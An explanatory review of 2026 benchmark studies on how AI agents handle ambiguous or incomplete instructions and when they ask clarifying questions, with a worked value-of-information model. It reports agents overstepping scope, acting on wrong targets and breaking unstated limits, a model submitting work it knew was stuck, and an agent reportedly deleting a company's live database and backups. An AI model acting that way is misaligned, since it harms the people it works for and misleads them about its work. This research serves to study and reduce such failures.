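*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version is complete, and the other six make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four *harnesses*, the programs that supply a model with context and run its tool calls, for a total of 20,160 runs. *Completion* means the agent produced the required result by the required steps, *compliance* means it stayed within the limits of the complete version, and *success* means both.

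| What was unclear | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
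| Constraint, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Averaged across the ambiguous and missing versions, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points when the goal was unclear. When a constraint was unclear, compliance fell by 73.0 points and completion by only 2.1.

Both results partly reflect how the runs were scored. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that sensibly stopped to ask about the goal counted as incomplete. Where a constraint was missing, the evaluator still held agents to limits they had never seen. In one scheduling task, the complete request forbade opening protected profiles. The version without the constraint instead told the agent to use any readiness or validation material that looked useful, so a careful person might have opened them too. The zero in the last row is therefore weak evidence about the agents' judgement. The ambiguous version is a fairer test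 because it kept a general ban on secret material. Fewer than half of the runs complied.

### How a finished task can hide the wrong interpretation

In the last row of the table, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with complete instructions, but they broke a limit in every task they finished. A check that only tests whether the work is done can't detect this, because it covers only what the wrong interpretation shares with the right one, its close alternative. For example, the message "folder deleted" is the same whether an agent deleted the right folder or the wrong one.

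Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, checked what the agents had changed. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks involved in running software systems, such as deleting a branch or restarting a service. For each family, they kept the system and the correct action fixed and wrote 32 instructions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. A program recorded whether the agent acted on a wrong target or exceeded the necessary scope. They tested five combinations of model and harness, using three models.

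How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% when it was vaguest. The share that acted on a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Agents can often work out what a vaguely worded action means if they know its target, but a phrase like "the old one" may fit several targets equally well.

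Depending on the combination, agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Vague instructions can't explain all of these cases, since agents sometimes exceeded the scope even when the target was unique.

### What happens when information is removed from long tasks

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed goals, constraints, inputs or context from long tasks in three existing benchmarks. They tested whether each omission mattered by running agents on the altered task several times. They classed an omission as critical if every attempt failed and as benign if the agents reliably succeeded. After discarding versions that had become a different, complete task, they had 285 altered tasks.

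Pu and colleagues took 100 tasks that models could solve from one benchmark, MCP-Atlas, and altered them, leaving critical gaps in half. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all 100 original tasks. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47 of the altered tasks, and on 78 when it had a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Because of how the tasks were selected and altered, the fall from 100 to 47 does not show how much harm vague instructions do in ordinary use. The rise from 47 to 78 is better evidence, because it compares the same altered tasks with and without the chance to ask questions.

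Pu and colleagues also found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" can be worse than deleting it, because the agent may confidently fill in the phrase without noticing the gap. The AM-Bench results are consistent with this, since agents asked about a missing goal more than twice as often as about an ambiguous one. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that asked with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. Success rose to 36.6% for missing goals and 31.6% for ambiguous ones, although it had been higher for ambiguous goals before this adjustment. For missing constraints it rose only to 3.2%, because so few agents had asked.

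### Why agreement between samples does not help

One way to detect an unclear request is to have the model answer it several times. If the answers differ, the request probably allows more than one reading, but it may be unclear even if they agree.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this with MBPP, a set of short programming problems. For 378 problems, they used versions with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, and drew ten programs per problem from each of three models. Two programs counted as equivalent if they gave the same outputs on the benchmark's test inputs. All ten programs were equivalent for 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified problems, depending on the model and the type of defect.

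For 23% to 55% of the underspecified problems, the ten programs agreed and none was correct, compared with roughly one in ten problems with their original descriptions. One of the original problems asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. The model consistently returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number.

Agreement among a model's answers measures how strongly the model favours one reading, not whether the user's words support that reading. If a model chooses the same reading 95% of the time, ten sampled answers will all match about 60% of the time. It takes about 300 samples to rule out a second reading that the model would give at least 1% of the time, by the same formula that gave the number of demonstrations needed to eliminate a rival. Even then, the user may want a reading that the model never produces.

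This limits any method that asks a question only when samples disagree. One such method raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on the ambiguous problems from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below its 75.8% on the original descriptions. For 23.0% of the ambiguous problems, the model produced a wrong program without asking anything.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a request has two interpretations, A and B, and the assistant gives A a probability of p. Let L_B be the cost of doing A when the user wants B, and L_A the cost of doing B when the user wants A. Doing A then costs (1 − p)L_B on average, and doing B costs pL_A. A reliable answer removes this loss, so the question is worth

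V = min[(1 − p)L_B, pL_A].

The assistant should ask if V is greater than the cost of asking.

For example, a manager tells the assistant to "get rid of last year's complaints". The assistant estimates a 90% chance that the manager wants them deleted for good and a 10% chance that archiving is enough. Deleting them wrongly would take 600 minutes of recovery work, so deleting loses 60 minutes on average. Archiving them wrongly would take one minute to fix, because the manager would just have to ask again, so archiving loses 0.9 minutes on average. Asking the manager first would save those 0.9 minutes but take two minutes of the manager's time. The assistant should therefore archive the complaints without asking, even though the manager probably wants them deleted.

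Now suppose the manager clearly wants a folder deleted, but there are two candidates. The assistant is 90% sure which one the manager means. Choosing wrongly would waste 600 minutes either way, so there is no longer a default that does little harm if wrong. Asking avoids an expected loss of 60 minutes, so the assistant should ask.

The manager's answer can also be wrong. If the manager misreads the question and names the wrong folder 5% of the time, the answer's value falls to 30 minutes. At 10% it falls to zero, because the answer is then no more reliable than the assistant's first guess.

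Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, sketch a proof that asking a question can't make the expected result worse if it changes nothing except what the assistant knows. Whatever the answer, the assistant can still do what it was going to do. A question therefore helps only if some answer would change the assistant's action. Asking whether the manager wants to save space or tidy up could remove a lot of uncertainty, but it is useless if the assistant would archive the complaints in either case.

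In the new method, a language model estimates these values before deciding whether to ask. On ambiguous factual questions, using GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as the new one but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated household, the new method satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences when the prompt included examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. All the users in these experiments were simulated.

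If the user will check the work, a mistake may lead to nothing worse than a correction. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure of its reading and a correction takes three minutes. Asking first would then save an average of 0.9 minutes of correction, so acting first is better if asking takes longer than that. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct answers, only their method needed fewer questions and corrections in total. But acting first works only if the user notices the mistake.

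*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea of valuing information in this way to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and adds that the burden of an interruption depends on when it comes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Its method needed no tuning and matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

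This calculation can fail because the assistant's estimate of p may be wrong. An assistant that is 99.9% sure of the wrong folder would value the question at 0.6 minutes and delete the folder without asking. The programming experiment suggests that models are often this sure of one reading when the request is ambiguous.

### Do models ask about what matters?

How often models ask for clarification varies widely. In LHAW, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs on MCP-Atlas, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked on a set of programming tasks. In UnderSpecBench, the rate ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. AM-Bench includes more recent models than either, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the three covers the strongest models of late 2026.

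Agents in UnderSpecBench asked more as the target became less clear, but the potential damage made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked in 42.0% of runs when a mistake would be contained and 47.1% when it would spread and be irreversible. Across all the combinations, agents acted about as often in both cases (65.5% and 64.0%), although in the formula a tenfold increase in both losses makes a question ten times as valuable. Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask when there is an obvious question to put. When the target is unclear, the agent can ask which candidate is meant, but greater danger doesn't point to any missing fact. This could also explain the low rate of questions about missing constraints in AM-Bench.

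In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents asked about the right things. They put 1,131 gaps into 300 tasks, half database queries and half software engineering. Many gaps became visible only once the agent had started work. A tool answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps, and agents had to resolve every gap to pass. The table shows the results for database queries, where passing means succeeding at least once in three attempts.

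| | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On software engineering, no model passed more than 9.4% of the tasks when it had to ask for missing information. The pass rates are low partly because an agent has to find every gap. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in 14% of attempts. Models also sometimes notice a problem without asking about it. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway.

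More reasoning doesn't reliably help. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort beyond a low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. It seems to have used the extra effort to write a better answer to the question as given.

### What changes how models ask

A sentence in the prompt can greatly change how many questions a model asks. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. Asking questions raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one. The 142 extra questions therefore raised the score by less than half as much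 per question as the first 124.

The harness also affects how often a model asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% of runs in the OpenCode harness, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking a more obvious option, but they did not test this.

Training can improve the questions models ask. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models that get no signal for reducing uncertainty tend towards safe, generic questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model on 3,000 examples of questions about incomplete software reports, but the model still used generic templates and often asked about details already in the report. The next stage used reinforcement learning to address both faults. Trinh and colleagues rewarded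 a 32-billion-parameter model for each question that addressed a gap, penalised irrelevant or repeated ones, and added a reward for the share of gaps it found. Its questions and its pass rate both improved. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software engineering, and vice versa, so the improvement was not limited to the kind of task it had trained on.

A separate check can catch guesses that the agent doesn't recognise as guesses. Before the agent carries out each proposed action, the system built by She and colleagues looks for evidence in the request and the history that supports the choice of tool, the details and the interpretation. On one safety benchmark, it misjudged 2.1% of the runs that contained a misaligned action, compared with 44.3% for a model that only judged whether the action was acceptable. On a second benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from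 32.4% to 18.7%.

### Acting on a default or asking

The argument for acting on a sensible default is that many gaps don't matter and questions use up people's attention. In LHAW, agents reliably filled the benign gaps by themselves. Between 44% and 74% of the questions asked in HiL-Bench were irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 asked unnecessarily in 38% of the LHAW runs in which it asked anything, according to a judge model. Constant requests for approval can also stop working as a safeguard. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, which may mean that many no longer read them closely.

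Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on LHAW's programming tasks are limited evidence for relying on defaults. It passed 79% with or without the option to ask questions, but it asked in only 11% of runs, so the equal pass rates don't show that answers would have been useless. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs on the same tasks, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask.

The case for asking is stronger when a mistake is hard to undo or hard to see. In UnderSpecBench, agents exceeded the necessary scope in at most 37.6% of runs on tasks that changed a single object, such as a file or a branch. The figure was 59.8% for tasks that controlled live traffic and deployments, and 77.2% for those that changed shared infrastructure. Ji and colleagues also describe a 2026 incident in which an agent reportedly deleted a company's live database and backups while working on its test system. A two-minute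 delay to ask a question would have been minor by comparison, but the agent would first have had to recognise that it might be in the wrong place.

An agent often can't see what is missing until it has looked around, so asking everything at the start doesn't work well. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written task, without database access, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. It makes more sense for an agent to explore first, take reversible steps on its best guess, and ask before irreversible ones. But agents rarely ask about limits nobody mentioned, so users have good reason to state them.
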